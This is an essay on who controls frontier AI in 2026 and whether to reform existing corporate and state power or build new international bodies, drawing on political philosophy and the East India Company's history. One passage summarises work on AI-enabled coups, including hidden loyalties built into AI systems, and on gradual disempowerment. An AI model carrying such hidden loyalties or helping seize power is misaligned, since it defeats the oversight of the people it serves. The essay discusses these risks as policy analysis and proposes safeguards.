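# Reforming existing power over frontier AI or building new international institutions

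## Who controls frontier AI, and two ways to change that

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of developing them. In 2026, a small number of companies make these systems. Most are American, and nearly all the rest are Chinese. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI probably have the most computing power, and Alibaba and DeepSeek are among the leading Chinese developers. Hundreds of millions of people use these companies' systems, and the strongest models can find and exploit software flaws on their own.

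Outside these companies and the governments with authority over them, almost nobody has a say in how the work is done. This is concentrated power, in which a few actors make decisions that bind or endanger many people who have little means of refusing or correcting them. Its critics propose two kinds of remedy. The first is reform, which leaves power with existing firms or states but changes how they use it, through internal rules, law, market pressure or political pressure. The second is a new institution, an international body with its own mandate and members, to which states or firms transfer some decision-making, inspection or ownership rights.

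### What the companies decide

Chesterman (2026), a law professor at the National University of Singapore, writes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that a small number of private firms make many of the decisions about what frontier AI to build, how quickly, with what safeguards, and when to release it. Release counts support this. Of the notable AI models released in 2025, companies produced 87 and universities one, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI). American organisations accounted for 50 models, Chinese ones for 30 and South Korean ones for 5. OpenAI alone released 19. The research organisation Epoch AI picks the models for this list by hand and does not claim the list is complete, so small gaps between firms or countries mean little. The United States and China lead the field, and their best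 models are close in performance. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI's (2026) summary of the survey.

How quickly a company can build frontier AI depends largely on compute, the specialised chips that developers use to train and run their models. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that the five developers with the most compute together had the use of less than half the world total, including rented chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rented most of theirs from cloud companies, so Anthropic depends on Google, a direct competitor, for some of its chips. Chip manufacturing is even more concentrated, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes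 almost every leading AI chip.

Within a company, one person may have the final say. Renta (2025) points out in *Who Will Control AI?* that Mark Zuckerberg holds over 60% of the votes at Meta. Outsiders have little information for judging the safeguards. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, which in Stanford HAI's view limits independent checks of safety claims.

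### What governments can withhold

Leverage is something an outside party can withhold or inflict to make the powerful accept a limit, and governments have it over these firms. Chips are the clearest example. The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and exporters now need a Commerce Department licence for each approved sale. These controls give the US government strong leverage, but it keeps changing how it uses them. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* traces these changes. The Biden administration extended the licence requirement to the whole world in January 2025. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the extension, then approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. In November 2026 it tightened the rules again, with licence requirements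 for five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore.

Control over the release of models is newer and much less clear. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises the order as directing agencies to work with the private sector on AI security. Developers may choose to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before its wider distribution. Just Security, a law and policy site, pointed out that the order expressly does not require developers to get a licence, and that the president could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without a statute.

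Within days of the order, the administration barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a ban the Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic. On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to entities vetted by the federal government, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). By July, according to unnamed CNBC sources cited in Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026), the White House was choosing which organisations could use both companies' restricted models, which the companies had previously decided themselves. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary. Two think tanks of opposite politics described the arrangement in nearly the same terms. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls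 it a de facto licensing system, and Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) adds the word "involuntary".

So the companies no longer have sole control over the release of the strongest American models, and Chesterman's list needs that amendment. They still mostly decide what to build and how fast.

A government can also influence AI companies by setting conditions for access to its market, as the European Union did when it adopted its AI Act in 2024. China went much further with its technology companies between 2020 and 2023, when it split Alibaba into six entities. Governments are also large customers. According to Lawfare, one Trump order forbids federal agencies to buy AI models that fail to pursue "objective truth". TechTarget doubts that "voluntary" review will be optional in practice for firms that bid for federal contracts. These powers are very unevenly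 distributed. The United States has authority over the chip designers and most of the leading developers, the European Union has a rich market, and a small country with neither has little leverage.

### Chesterman's objection to "we"

Chesterman's essay reviews *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, a 600-page book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas. Much of Chesterman's criticism concerns the word "we", which Maas uses more than 400 times, often to say that "we" must get AI governance right, and soon. Chesterman thinks there is no such "we". One can argue that humanity needs global rules without explaining why the people with power over AI would make them. That power is also divided, since states can coerce and regulate, while companies control the technical decisions, the infrastructure and the expertise without which regulation cannot work. Neither side has much incentive to use its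 power for a common end.

The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, illustrates the difficulty. In it, states committed to keeping their digital legislation in line with human rights law, but only "call[ed] on" companies to respect human rights. Individual users have even less power. Chesterman's *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) describes leverage and interest as inversely related: users would benefit from restraint but have no leverage to secure it, and the companies that do have leverage have no interest in restraint that reduces their profit.

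This is a serious objection to much institutional design, but a designer can answer it by stating who would give up what, and what they would get in return or suffer if they refused. Chesterman does not name such an actor himself. The closest he comes to giving a motive is his claim that major changes to the institutions of world order have required a crisis. His objection also applies to reform, which advocates of reform sometimes miss. "Companies should slow down" identifies who should act more clearly than "we should govern AI", but it does not say who would make companies slow down.

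### Reform, new institutions and the ground between

A clear example of reform is the voluntary accord between the White House and six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026 and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They still make every decision they made before. No comparable example of a new institution exists, but one could be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, and have inspectors who could enter data centres. Academics, company leaders and the UN Secretary-General have all drawn on that analogy, and a 2026 call for a new UN body has revived the idea.

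Three terms help in judging either kind of scheme. The accord is a voluntary commitment, a promise by a firm or state that no court or regulator can enforce. Its auditors are meant to supply verification, meaning that someone other than the promisor checks whether the promise is kept. In a more mechanical form of verification, Nvidia will require some overseas data centres to run a tool that establishes which chips they have and where, so that the Commerce Department can audit them, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*. Verification changes little if a bad result has no consequences. Accountability is the duty to answer to someone who can impose consequences, and under the accord it is hard to say who that would be, apart from the companies' own boards.

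Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. In the United States, worries about it rest so far more on the industry's access to government and the weakness of oversight than on proven favours. The government did not publish its framework for reviewing frontier models, and the only companies that had read it by September were big ones, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner, in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), could not establish which models it covered. By Stanford HAI's count, industry's share of witnesses at hearings on AI has risen from 13% to 37%, making it the largest group. The federal centre that tests frontier models has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent leader and no longer publishes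 its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that the centre will soften findings out of deference to the industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring it more money.

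Several options fall between a company's promise and a new world agency, and combine elements of both. Governments can, for example, give an existing international body new work. The Global Digital Compact did this at the UN, where an International Scientific Panel on AI met for the first time in July 2026. An established organisation already has members and staff, but it also has established ways of working. Chesterman notes that UN bodies are often ill-suited to the direct participation of private companies, or firmly against it. This is a handicap for AI because the companies hold most of the knowledge.

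A club of states can agree on rules among a few governments and invite others later. The G7, a group of rich industrial democracies, has done this for AI. Middle powers could also form a club. These are states with large markets or diplomatic weight that do not lead in frontier AI, such as Canada, Germany, India and Japan. Clubs can act quickly but can also lose interest quickly. The 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain began a series on AI safety and prompted many governments to set up national safety institutes. Within two years the British and American institutes had been renamed, and the Paris summit had replaced "safety" with "action" in its title. Clubs also leave out many states. The UN found in 2024 that all the G7 members had joined each of the seven leading governance initiatives, while about a hundred states had joined none.

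Shared ownership goes further, because the members own the laboratory or the computers instead of regulating someone else's. The usual model is CERN, the European physics laboratory that a group of governments runs together. Owners often decide by weighted voting, in which the number of votes each member has usually depends on its contribution or use. Chesterman also discusses nationalisation, in which a single state takes ownership, and cites Britain's takeover of the East India Company as a precedent. But moving a decision from an American company to the American government gives people in Kenya or Brazil no more say in it.

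### Three different complaints

Critics of the present arrangement have different objections. Some fear that the companies or governments in charge will use their power dangerously, for instance by releasing a system that nobody can control. Chesterman regards the absence of red lines against uncontrollable AI as the central gap in global governance. On this view, who decides matters less than whether the limits are sound and can be verified. Even Washington's restriction of GPT-5.6 would count as progress if the security judgement behind it was good. Outsiders cannot easily assess that judgement. Saif Khan, an adviser in the Biden administration, called the approvals "opaque, almost vibes-based" in remarks to Politico reported by PYMNTS.

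A different complaint is that the powerful use their position unfairly. A model can be safe and still enrich a few shareholders while leaving workers, or countries that cannot get access, worse off. Chesterman remarks in *Silicon Sovereigns* that debates on AI governance seldom ask who will win and who will lose, and that many people in developing countries worry less about misuse than about being left behind. About 750 million people lack stable electricity, and more than two billion have no internet connection. Better safety testing does not help them, though taxes, competition law, cheaper access or a share of the income might.

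The remaining complaint is about consent, and it would stand even if every decision were safe and fair. A power is legitimate when the people subject to it have good reason to accept its right to decide. The foreigners who lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 lost it because of a decision by a government they do not elect and cannot remove. The remedy has to give people some say, whether through a vote, a seat or a right to refuse. Domestic reform can do that for a country's own citizens through their elected legislature, but it does much less for everyone else.

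The remedies can conflict with one another. Chip controls may keep some actors from getting a dangerous capability, but they impose a decision on other countries without their consent and widen the gap in access. A body with one vote for each state would do much to secure countries' consent, but it might be too slow to stop a hazardous release. A jointly owned developer could spread votes and income among its members, but it would also give each of them a financial interest in releasing early.

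## The arguments for reforming existing power and for building new institutions

The case for reform usually starts from the fact that somebody already holds power over frontier AI. Courts, tax authorities, customers and voters can put pressure on an existing company or government, but not on an institution that nobody has founded.

Thomas Nagel's *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005) gives the history behind this idea, although it is about global inequality rather than technology. Nagel follows Thomas Hobbes in holding that justice needs a sovereign, because people cannot reliably keep to fair rules without some assurance that others will too. He adds that citizens owe one another a fair distribution of wealth because their state coerces them in their own name. People who share no state owe each other less, mainly relief from extreme suffering and respect for basic rights. Nagel thinks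 that states usually concentrated power first and became just later, when the people they governed demanded a voice, sometimes by threatening revolution.

An argument for reforming the present powers over AI can borrow this history:

1. People have won legitimate government by making demands on a power that already ruled them.
2. A few companies and governments already control frontier AI, and no world body does.
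3. People who want legitimate control of AI should therefore make their demands on those companies and governments.

Nagel himself, by contrast, expects any global justice to come through global institutions that start out unjust and illegitimate and that suit the most powerful states. In his view, these institutions must exist before there is a global power for people to contest. On this view, outsiders might do well to accept an AI agency that the United States and China dominate, and try to change its voting rules later.

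Nagel's history supports less than either camp needs. He describes only cases where legitimacy arose. Plenty of concentrated powers collapsed, or lasted for centuries without becoming legitimate, so anyone who founds an unjust body in the hope of reforming it can't know how likely reform is. In a student blog post, *Nagel's Theory of an Illegitimate Global Power Regime*, Ella (2023) gives a reason to think reform is less likely for a global body. The American colonists beat Britain with help from France, Spain and the Netherlands, which expected to profit from a British defeat. If every rich state benefits from the global body, the poor ones have no rich ally to turn to. Discontented members might also leave the body instead of reforming it. A threat to leave an AI agency would matter only if it came from a state with chips or leading developers.

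Nagel's view is also hard to use on behalf of people abroad. He thinks a state owes foreigners no egalitarian justification for its immigration rules, because it enforces those rules against them without claiming to act in their name. By the same reasoning, the US government owed no such justification to the foreigners it cut off from Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

Miklosi (2016), in *Collective responsibility and the scope of justice*, traces this result to an assumption that an inequality can be unjust only if some agent is responsible for it. Many people acting separately do not form such an agent unless a central procedure decides for them. The AI race fits this description well. Each developer may behave defensibly, given what its rivals are doing, while together they endanger everybody and nobody has to answer for it. Miklosi rejects the assumption and also argues that, even on Nagel's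 own account of authority, standards of justice should apply to the system of states as a whole. Mraz, in a thesis on Nagel, goes further and finds no good ground in Nagel's premises for denying a duty to build a global political community. If that is right, people owe each other some effort to create the missing institution and cannot just wait for an unjust one to appear.

### Niebuhr on community and government

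Reinhold Niebuhr, an American theologian who wrote widely on foreign policy, doubted that founding institutions could create such a community. His essay "The Illusion of World Government" appeared in *Foreign Affairs* in 1949, when many campaigners hoped that a world constitution would prevent nuclear war. Niebuhr argued that a government holds together only if its subjects already form a community, and that it can do little to create one. Humanity had some common ties, such as trade, a sense of moral obligation across borders and the fear of mutual destruction, but he thought them too weak. Americans and Russians feared each other more than they feared a shared catastrophe. He concluded that a world constitution would either be ignored or need a tyrant to enforce it.

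Lovin reports in *Grand Illusions and Modest Proposal* that Niebuhr had made a related point in *The Nation*, writing that communities had "a long history of organic cohesion" before they began consciously to redesign themselves, and that much of the enthusiasm for world government was openly anti-Russian. There is similar suspicion over AI. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) report in *Global AI governance* that at the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in 2023, a Chinese delegate said American export controls were undermining the prospects for cooperation.

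This is a strong argument against a world government but a weaker one against a narrow agency. States do not have to trust each other much if they let inspectors count the chips in their data centres. France and West Germany, with four other states, put their coal and steel under a common authority in 1952, only seven years after the war. But they had American support and a common fear of the Soviet Union, which Niebuhr could have counted as the beginnings of a community.

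Niebuhr later changed his position. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) reports that around 1960 he and Hans Morgenthau, another sceptic of grand schemes, both concluded that nuclear weapons had made a world state logically necessary. But people may need an institution and still be unable to build it, so Niebuhr's 1949 argument still stands. Much writing on AI has the same gap, arguing from the size of the danger to the need for a world body without addressing what would hold that body together.

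### Rivals and people without a vote

Supporters of new institutions rely heavily on the argument that a developer or state that slows down alone may lose the lead to a rival, so domestic reform will stop short of anything that would give up the lead. Suppose two rivals each gain 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one slows down, it gains 0 and the other gains 4. Each rival then does better by racing, because it gains 4 instead of 3 if the other slows down and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Both race and gain 1, although both would have preferred 3.

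An outside body can change this if it catches cheats and punishes them. If it has a 50% chance of detecting a secret race and imposes a penalty of 4, a country that races secretly can expect to lose 2. Racing then yields 2 against a rival who slows down, less than the 3 from keeping the bargain, and −1 against a rival who races, less than the 0 from slowing down.

Whether a treaty could work depends on the payoffs, and people disagree about them. Someone who thinks advanced AI is dangerous to its own maker might value winning the race at 2 instead of 4. With that payoff, each side would slow down if it could be sure the other was doing so, so verification would be enough without any penalty. Someone who thinks the winner will dominate the world might value winning at 40, and no penalty that a treaty body could plausibly impose would outweigh that.

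The argument also falls short of justifying a world body. A single American law can bind every American developer. International arrangements are needed to manage rivalry between states, and few states are in the race. Roberts and colleagues accept that, legitimacy aside, an agreement between China, the EU and the United States might be enough to reduce the main risks.

A separate argument is based on consent. People should have a say in decisions that could do them grave harm. Decisions about frontier AI could gravely harm people almost anywhere, yet the governments with authority over the developers answer, at most, to their own citizens. On this view, some of the authority over these decisions should pass to a body that also represents people in other countries.

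The opening premise needs a limit, because nearly everything a large country does, including setting interest rates and farm subsidies, affects people elsewhere. Defenders can restrict it to severe harms that are hard to escape or reverse. Even then, an international body gives seats to governments, so a dictatorship's seat gives its subjects no voice, and votes in proportion to population or wealth would give small countries very little influence.

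Outsiders can get some of what they want without a vote. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, which they distinguish from a right to a say in how it is governed. Two of their examples show how much such benefits can depend on the technology's owner. In London in the early 1600s, the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons, developed obstetric forceps and kept them secret for more than three generations, while mothers and children died in births that the instrument could have made safer. In 1959, Volvo patented the three-point seat belt and let its competitors use it without royalties. An AI company could share its technology as Volvo did without any new institution, but if it chose to withhold it as the Chamberlens did, people who depend on its goodwill would have no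 means of stopping it.

### Kant's fear of a world state

Immanuel Kant raised the classic objection to a single world authority in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). He argued that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and that a world state would sink into a "soulless despotism" and then into anarchy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) explains that he preferred a federation of free republics, which would secure each member's freedom without acquiring the powers of a state.

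Scholars disagree about what Kant feared. Pauline Kleingeld thinks he objected only to a world state formed by violence, and Arthur Ripstein reads the passage as a rejection of colonialism. Fang, in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, replies that Kant knew most states had begun in violence and still thought they could improve. In Fang's view, states improve when their people discuss public affairs and become politically educated. Rulers permit this partly because they have rivals and need the wealth that freer trade and industry bring. A world state would have no rivals, and its business would be too remote from most people's lives to hold their attention.

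Nagel hopes that people will reform an unjust global power much as they reformed unjust states. But on Fang's reading of Kant, a global power would lack the conditions that made reform possible within states. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* warns that people could not emigrate to escape a bad world government. It describes global despotism as the gravest but least likely danger of world government.

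Koenig-Archibugi argues in *The controversial case for a world government* that even a full world government need not bring tyranny. Supporters of an AI agency can make the more modest reply that its founders can limit its powers. An inspectorate that may enter data centres and publish its findings has no army or police, and a member that objects can withdraw. Founders could also divide the agency's powers. Kant called a state despotic when the same person makes the laws and carries them out, so one part of the agency could set limits, another could inspect, and an independent court could hear appeals.

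The reply is weaker when the body itself holds something dangerous. A shared AI developer, such as the company that the philosopher William MacAskill has proposed, might own the world's strongest AI systems, and its charter would then have to restrain whoever controlled them. Limits strict enough to keep an agency from oppressing anyone may also leave it too weak to stop the United States or China.

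### Why the powerful have accepted limits

In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed that Europe's princes give up the right to make war and let a permanent congress settle their disputes. Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought the plan perfectly rational, but he also thought the princes would never agree to it voluntarily and that only a revolution could bring it about. Chesterman makes much the same complaint about AI governance when he asks who "we" are. Still, rulers have sometimes accepted limits, and scholars have offered three explanations.

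Douglass North and Barry Weingast examined England after the Glorious Revolution of 1688 in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). The Stuart kings had forced subjects to lend to them and changed the repayment terms at will, so lenders were wary. After 1688, Parliament controlled the Crown's finances and judges became more independent. A king who broke his word also risked the fate of Charles I, whom Parliament's side had executed, or James II, who had lost his throne. The government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on its large long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s.

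A ruler can gain by losing the power to default. Suppose a king wants to borrow 100 for a war that is worth 150 to him, and must repay 110. Once he has the money, he gains 40 if he repays and 150 if he defaults. Lenders foresee the default and refuse the loan, so he gets nothing. If Parliament can make him repay, they lend and he gains 40.

Other economic historians doubt that 1688 had so large an effect. Gregory Clark found no break in private returns on capital at that date, and Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that the government's borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades afterwards. These findings weaken the claim about England's growth more than they weaken the logic of commitment, which could also apply to AI. A foreign hospital or ministry considering an American model now has reason to fear losing access overnight. Washington and the developers could win more such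 customers by letting an outside arbiter hold them to a promise of continued supply.

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that nineteenth-century elites accepted limits on their power because they feared revolution. They gave the vote to people who would use it to tax them. The threat of revolution came and went, and the poor knew that elites could withdraw other concessions once it passed. The vote was harder to take back, so it made the elites' promise to redistribute wealth believable. The British prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament in 1831 that he meant his reform to prevent the need for a revolution.

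A ten-year example, with invented numbers, shows why money alone may not be enough. A country produces 100 a year, of which the elite takes 70 and the workers 30. The workers can revolt only in the first year. A revolt would halve output that year and every year after, but the workers would get all of the remaining 50 each year.

| What happens in the first year | Workers' total over ten years | Elite's total over ten years |
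|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes and nobody revolts | 300 | 700 |
| The elite gives up its whole income for one year | 370 | 630 |
| The workers revolt | 500 | 0 |
| The elite grants the vote, and taxes raise the workers' share to 55 a year | 550 | 450 |

If the elite are generous for only one year, the workers end up with 370, so they would revolt to get 500. They would accept 55 a year if they believed the promise, but the elite would break it once the danger had passed. The vote is worth 550 to the workers, and the elite lose far less by granting it than they would in a revolt. If the workers could threaten revolt every year, however, the elite would have to keep paying and might never need to grant the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson offer this as a reason Germany, with its strong socialist movement, built a welfare state before it became fully democratic.

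Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico (2004) argue that even without a threat of revolt, much of the British elite wanted a wider franchise because politicians with more voters to please would spend less on favours and more on public goods, such as clean water. If they are right, a split among the powerful can partly replace pressure from below as a cause of reform. AI companies that want common safety rules, and resent rivals who ignore them, might push for reform in a similar way.

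All three explanations concern people inside one country. Kenyans, for example, cannot revolt against the American government or vote in its elections. Foreign states need other sources of leverage, such as markets, minerals or chipmaking equipment.

### If rulers no longer need their people

Rulers accepted limits on their power when they needed lenders, workers, soldiers or taxpayers. Advanced AI could undermine these bargains by reducing that need. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil. A government funded by oil has less reason to educate its people or listen to them, and Drago and Laine expect the same of governments and companies that get their income from AI labour.

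Jan Kulveit and colleagues develop the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They contend that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because they cannot run without people. If AI gradually takes over the work, each step may look sensible but still reduce people's bargaining power. This can happen without anyone planning it or any AI rebelling. Losses in one area can also speed up losses in another. For example, a company that no longer needs workers can use its profits to lobby a state that no longer depends on income tax.

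Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a quicker route in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Someone who seizes power today needs the help of soldiers and officials, who may refuse. AI systems loyal to one leader would remove that obstacle. They also fear that someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that others later rely on, or that a small group could keep the most powerful models for itself.

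In the ten-year example, suppose automated policing cuts the chance of a successful revolt to one in ten, and workers who fail go back to their old income. Revolt is then worth 320 (50 from the chance of success plus 270 from the chance of failure), compared with 300 for staying quiet. The elite can buy peace with a single payment of a little over 20, so it has no reason to grant the vote. Similarly, a king who can fund his war with income from his machines doesn't need Parliament's help to borrow.

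One reply is that this dependence still exists, since developers need engineers, customers, electricity and Taiwanese chips. People and states with leverage now could trade it for rights that would be hard to withdraw later, as the workers do in the example. Norway is a somewhat encouraging case, since it was a settled democracy before it found large oil reserves in 1969 and has remained one. But its rulers still needed Norwegians for nearly everything except oil revenue. Rights on paper would be less secure if machines could also do the work of the police and the courts.

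Another reply is that the powerful will go on depending on one another even if they stop depending on ordinary people. A government may need a foreign supplier's chip-making machines, and it will want to know what models a rival is training. This dependence could sustain a treaty between states, but it would not by itself protect citizens. To protect them, Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, outsiders to test for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to have access to the strongest capabilities. These are reforms, and somebody would have to make developers adopt them before citizens lose their leverage.

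### Why states create new bodies last

Governments that want international rules seldom start by founding an organisation. Joseph Jupille, Walter Mattli and Duncan Snidal explain in *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce* (2013) that officials have limited time and information, so they settle for the first arrangement that is good enough. They start with the institution that already handles the problem. If that fails, they turn to another existing body, and if none will do, they try to change one. They create a new institution only when those options have failed, because it takes the most resources and its results are the hardest to predict. For AI, a government might first apply existing human rights law, then take a technical standard to a friendlier standards body, then ask a UN agency to widen its mandate, and only then propose a new agency.

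This theory describes how governments behave and doesn't show that they choose well. A government that accepts the first tolerable option may keep a poor institution for years. In their survey *International AI Institutions* (2023), Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos set out a similar range of choices for AI and counted 49 proposals for new bodies. They suggest that new institutions may suit the novelty and stakes of advanced AI better than old ones, but warn that recent trends often push states towards extending existing ones.

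Roberts and colleagues think the states are right to do so. They describe AI governance as a weak "regime complex", a loose set of overlapping institutions with no single centre, and they would strengthen the links between its parts before adding new ones. They judge each option by whether it helps states and others to coordinate, and by whether its procedures are democratic. They think a central agency does badly on coordination, because rivalry makes states reluctant to join and the agency's mandate could be out of date before its members agreed to revise it. The IAEA, founded in 1957, gained substantial powers only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and consensus about the nuclear danger had helped. There is no such consensus about AI. A UN body would have a strong mandate from its member states, but technology companies would have more commercial reason to capture it than anyone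 had to capture the IAEA.

They take climate policy as their model. After the 2009 Copenhagen conference failed to produce a meaningful global agreement, efforts shifted towards many smaller commitments by states, cities and companies, all informed by an expert panel. For AI, they suggest that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, could provide the expertise for now, ideally at the request of the more representative G20.

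Roberts and colleagues' own evidence shows how much strengthening the existing bodies need. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but fewer than a quarter had worked with it on the proposed policy tools by 2023. Four international bodies write AI standards, so companies can choose the body whose standards they prefer. Roberts and colleagues also admit that participants in a decentralised system can shirk or break their promises, and that campaign groups with little money cannot attend every forum.

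Their claim that AI lacks the physical bottlenecks of nuclear technology is weaker. It is true of AI in general, much of which runs on ordinary computers, but frontier AI needs enormous numbers of advanced chips. Few companies can make these chips, and inspectors could count them.

The expert body they hoped for now exists in some form, as the UN's scientific panel on AI. They had thought a UN body desirable but doubted that states would manage to set one up. The panel can inform governments, which is a much smaller task than inspecting a data centre or ordering a halt to training. States could give those powers to an existing organisation, which would already have a building and staff. But they would still have to negotiate who may inspect whom and what happens to a member that refuses, and this bargaining over power is what makes a new institution so difficult to create.

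## The East India Company under Parliament, 1773–1858

Parliament already had authority over the East India Company, so Britain did not have to found a new institution to restrain it. English merchants had set up the Company in 1600 under a royal charter that gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. In 1765 it became the effective ruler of a large part of India, with its own taxes and army. Parliament took control of the Company in stages and ended its role in governing India in 1858.

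### Bengal, famine and near-bankruptcy

The Company's troops beat the Mughal emperor and his allies at Buxar in 1764. The next year the emperor gave the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect the taxes of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. Courtenay Ilbert's *Government of India*, a legal history by a former official of British India, calls the result a dual government. The Company collected the revenue and controlled the army, while a local prince with no real power remained responsible for criminal justice.

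Anyone could buy the Company's stock, and several thousand people did, according to Bowen's *People* (2009). Owning £500 of stock gave a shareholder a vote in the shareholders' assembly, the Court of Proprietors. Over the directors' objections, the proprietors raised the dividend from 6% to 10% in 1766 and to 12.5% in 1767. The government also wanted a share of the profits. William Pitt the Elder preferred taxing Indian profits to taxing the American colonies, as the Journal of the American Revolution's *The East India Company and Parliament's "Fateful Decision" of 1767* (2019) recounts. In 1767 Parliament capped the dividend at 10% and charged the Company £400,000 a year for keeping its territory.

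Few MPs could judge whether the Company had that much to give. Only 19 of those elected in 1768 had ever been to India, and seven of them were Company directors, according to *The policy-makers* (Bowen, 2009). The Company was not rich, although its employees were. A parliamentary committee traced £5.9 million in payments that Indian princes and others in Bengal had made between 1757 and 1766, mostly to the Company's people. The Company itself had debts of over £6 million and an army of about 30,000 to pay.

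Hyder Ali, the ruler of Mysore, defeated the Company's forces in the south in 1769, and its stock crashed. Famine struck Bengal that year. Ilbert puts the dead at more than a third of the population, and other estimates range from one million to ten million deaths. The Company spent little on relief and kept up its tax demands. Warren Hastings, who became governor of Bengal in 1772, reported that the Company had collected more tax in 1771 than in 1768, before the famine.

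In June 1772 a London banker, Alexander Fordyce, ruined his bank by betting against Company stock, and credit became scarce across Britain. The directors admitted in July that the Company would be £1,293,000 short over the next three months. In August they told the prime minister, Lord North, that it needed a public loan of at least £1 million to survive.

### The Regulating Act of 1773

The loan of £1.4 million at 4% interest gave Parliament leverage over the Company. In return, the Company had to hold its dividend to 6% until it repaid the money, and had to show its accounts to the Treasury every six months. Under a second law, the Regulating Act, Parliament chose a governor-general, Hastings, and four councillors to run Bengal for five years. The directors had to pass their letters from India on to ministers. Officials could no longer accept presents from Indian rulers, and the most senior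 could not trade for themselves. Parliament tried to keep the councillors honest by paying each of them £10,000 a year, compared with £80 early in the century.

Parliament's stated reasons for the Regulating Act concerned British creditors more than Bengal. MPs struck out "Oppressions" and a phrase about the nation's "great Scandal and Dishonour" from the draft in Milestone Documents' *British Regulating Act*. The preamble as passed, in Fordham University's *An Act For Establishing Certain Regulations*, refers only to "various abuses" that had injured public credit and commercial interests.

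The historian William Dalrymple estimates that about 40% of MPs owned Company stock, according to Common Dreams' *Destruction of East India Company Gives US Lawmakers a Blueprint*, although the proportion must have varied from one Parliament to the next. These MPs could not stop the 1773 laws, which passed by enormous majorities. Shareholders had more success in their own assembly, the Court of Proprietors. When the Commons demanded Hastings's recall in 1782, the directors were willing to dismiss him, but the Court overruled them and kept him in office.

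Parliament had also provided for a supreme court in Calcutta to hear complaints against British subjects and Company employees. For a few years the court gave some Indians a remedy. In the Patna case, an Indian plaintiff won heavy damages from officers of a Company council. But the court also tried to summon people throughout Bengal to answer under English law, which few of them knew. Hastings's council once sent soldiers to drive off court officers trying to serve a writ on a landholder.

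Parliament settled this quarrel in 1781, largely in the council's favour. It removed tax collection from the court's jurisdiction and gave the governor-general and council immunity for their official acts, except for orders that affected British subjects. British residents, but not Indians, could therefore still challenge official orders in that court.

### Fox's bill, Pitt's Act and the trial of Hastings

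The proprietors' defence of Hastings helped convince both government and opposition that the 1773 arrangement had failed. Charles James Fox's India Bill of 1783 would have replaced the directors and proprietors with seven commissioners named by Parliament. The commissioners would have controlled every appointment in the Company's service, and opponents accused Fox of wanting these jobs for his friends. The Company campaigned against the bill, but it passed the Commons easily. George III, who had his own reasons for wanting to be rid of Fox, then let the Lords know that he would treat anyone who voted for it as an enemy. The Lords rejected the bill, which left the directors and proprietors in place.

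William Pitt the Younger, who replaced him, avoided the same fight by leaving most appointments to the directors. His India Act of 1784 still gave ministers much of the control that Fox had sought. A new Board of Control, made up of six ministers and privy councillors, could read all the Company's papers, rewrite its dispatches to India and send its own orders if the directors delayed. The proprietors could no longer overturn a decision that the Board had approved. Chandra, in *The relations between the court*, calls this system of two bodies with overlapping powers a "dyarchy". It lasted with few changes until 1858.

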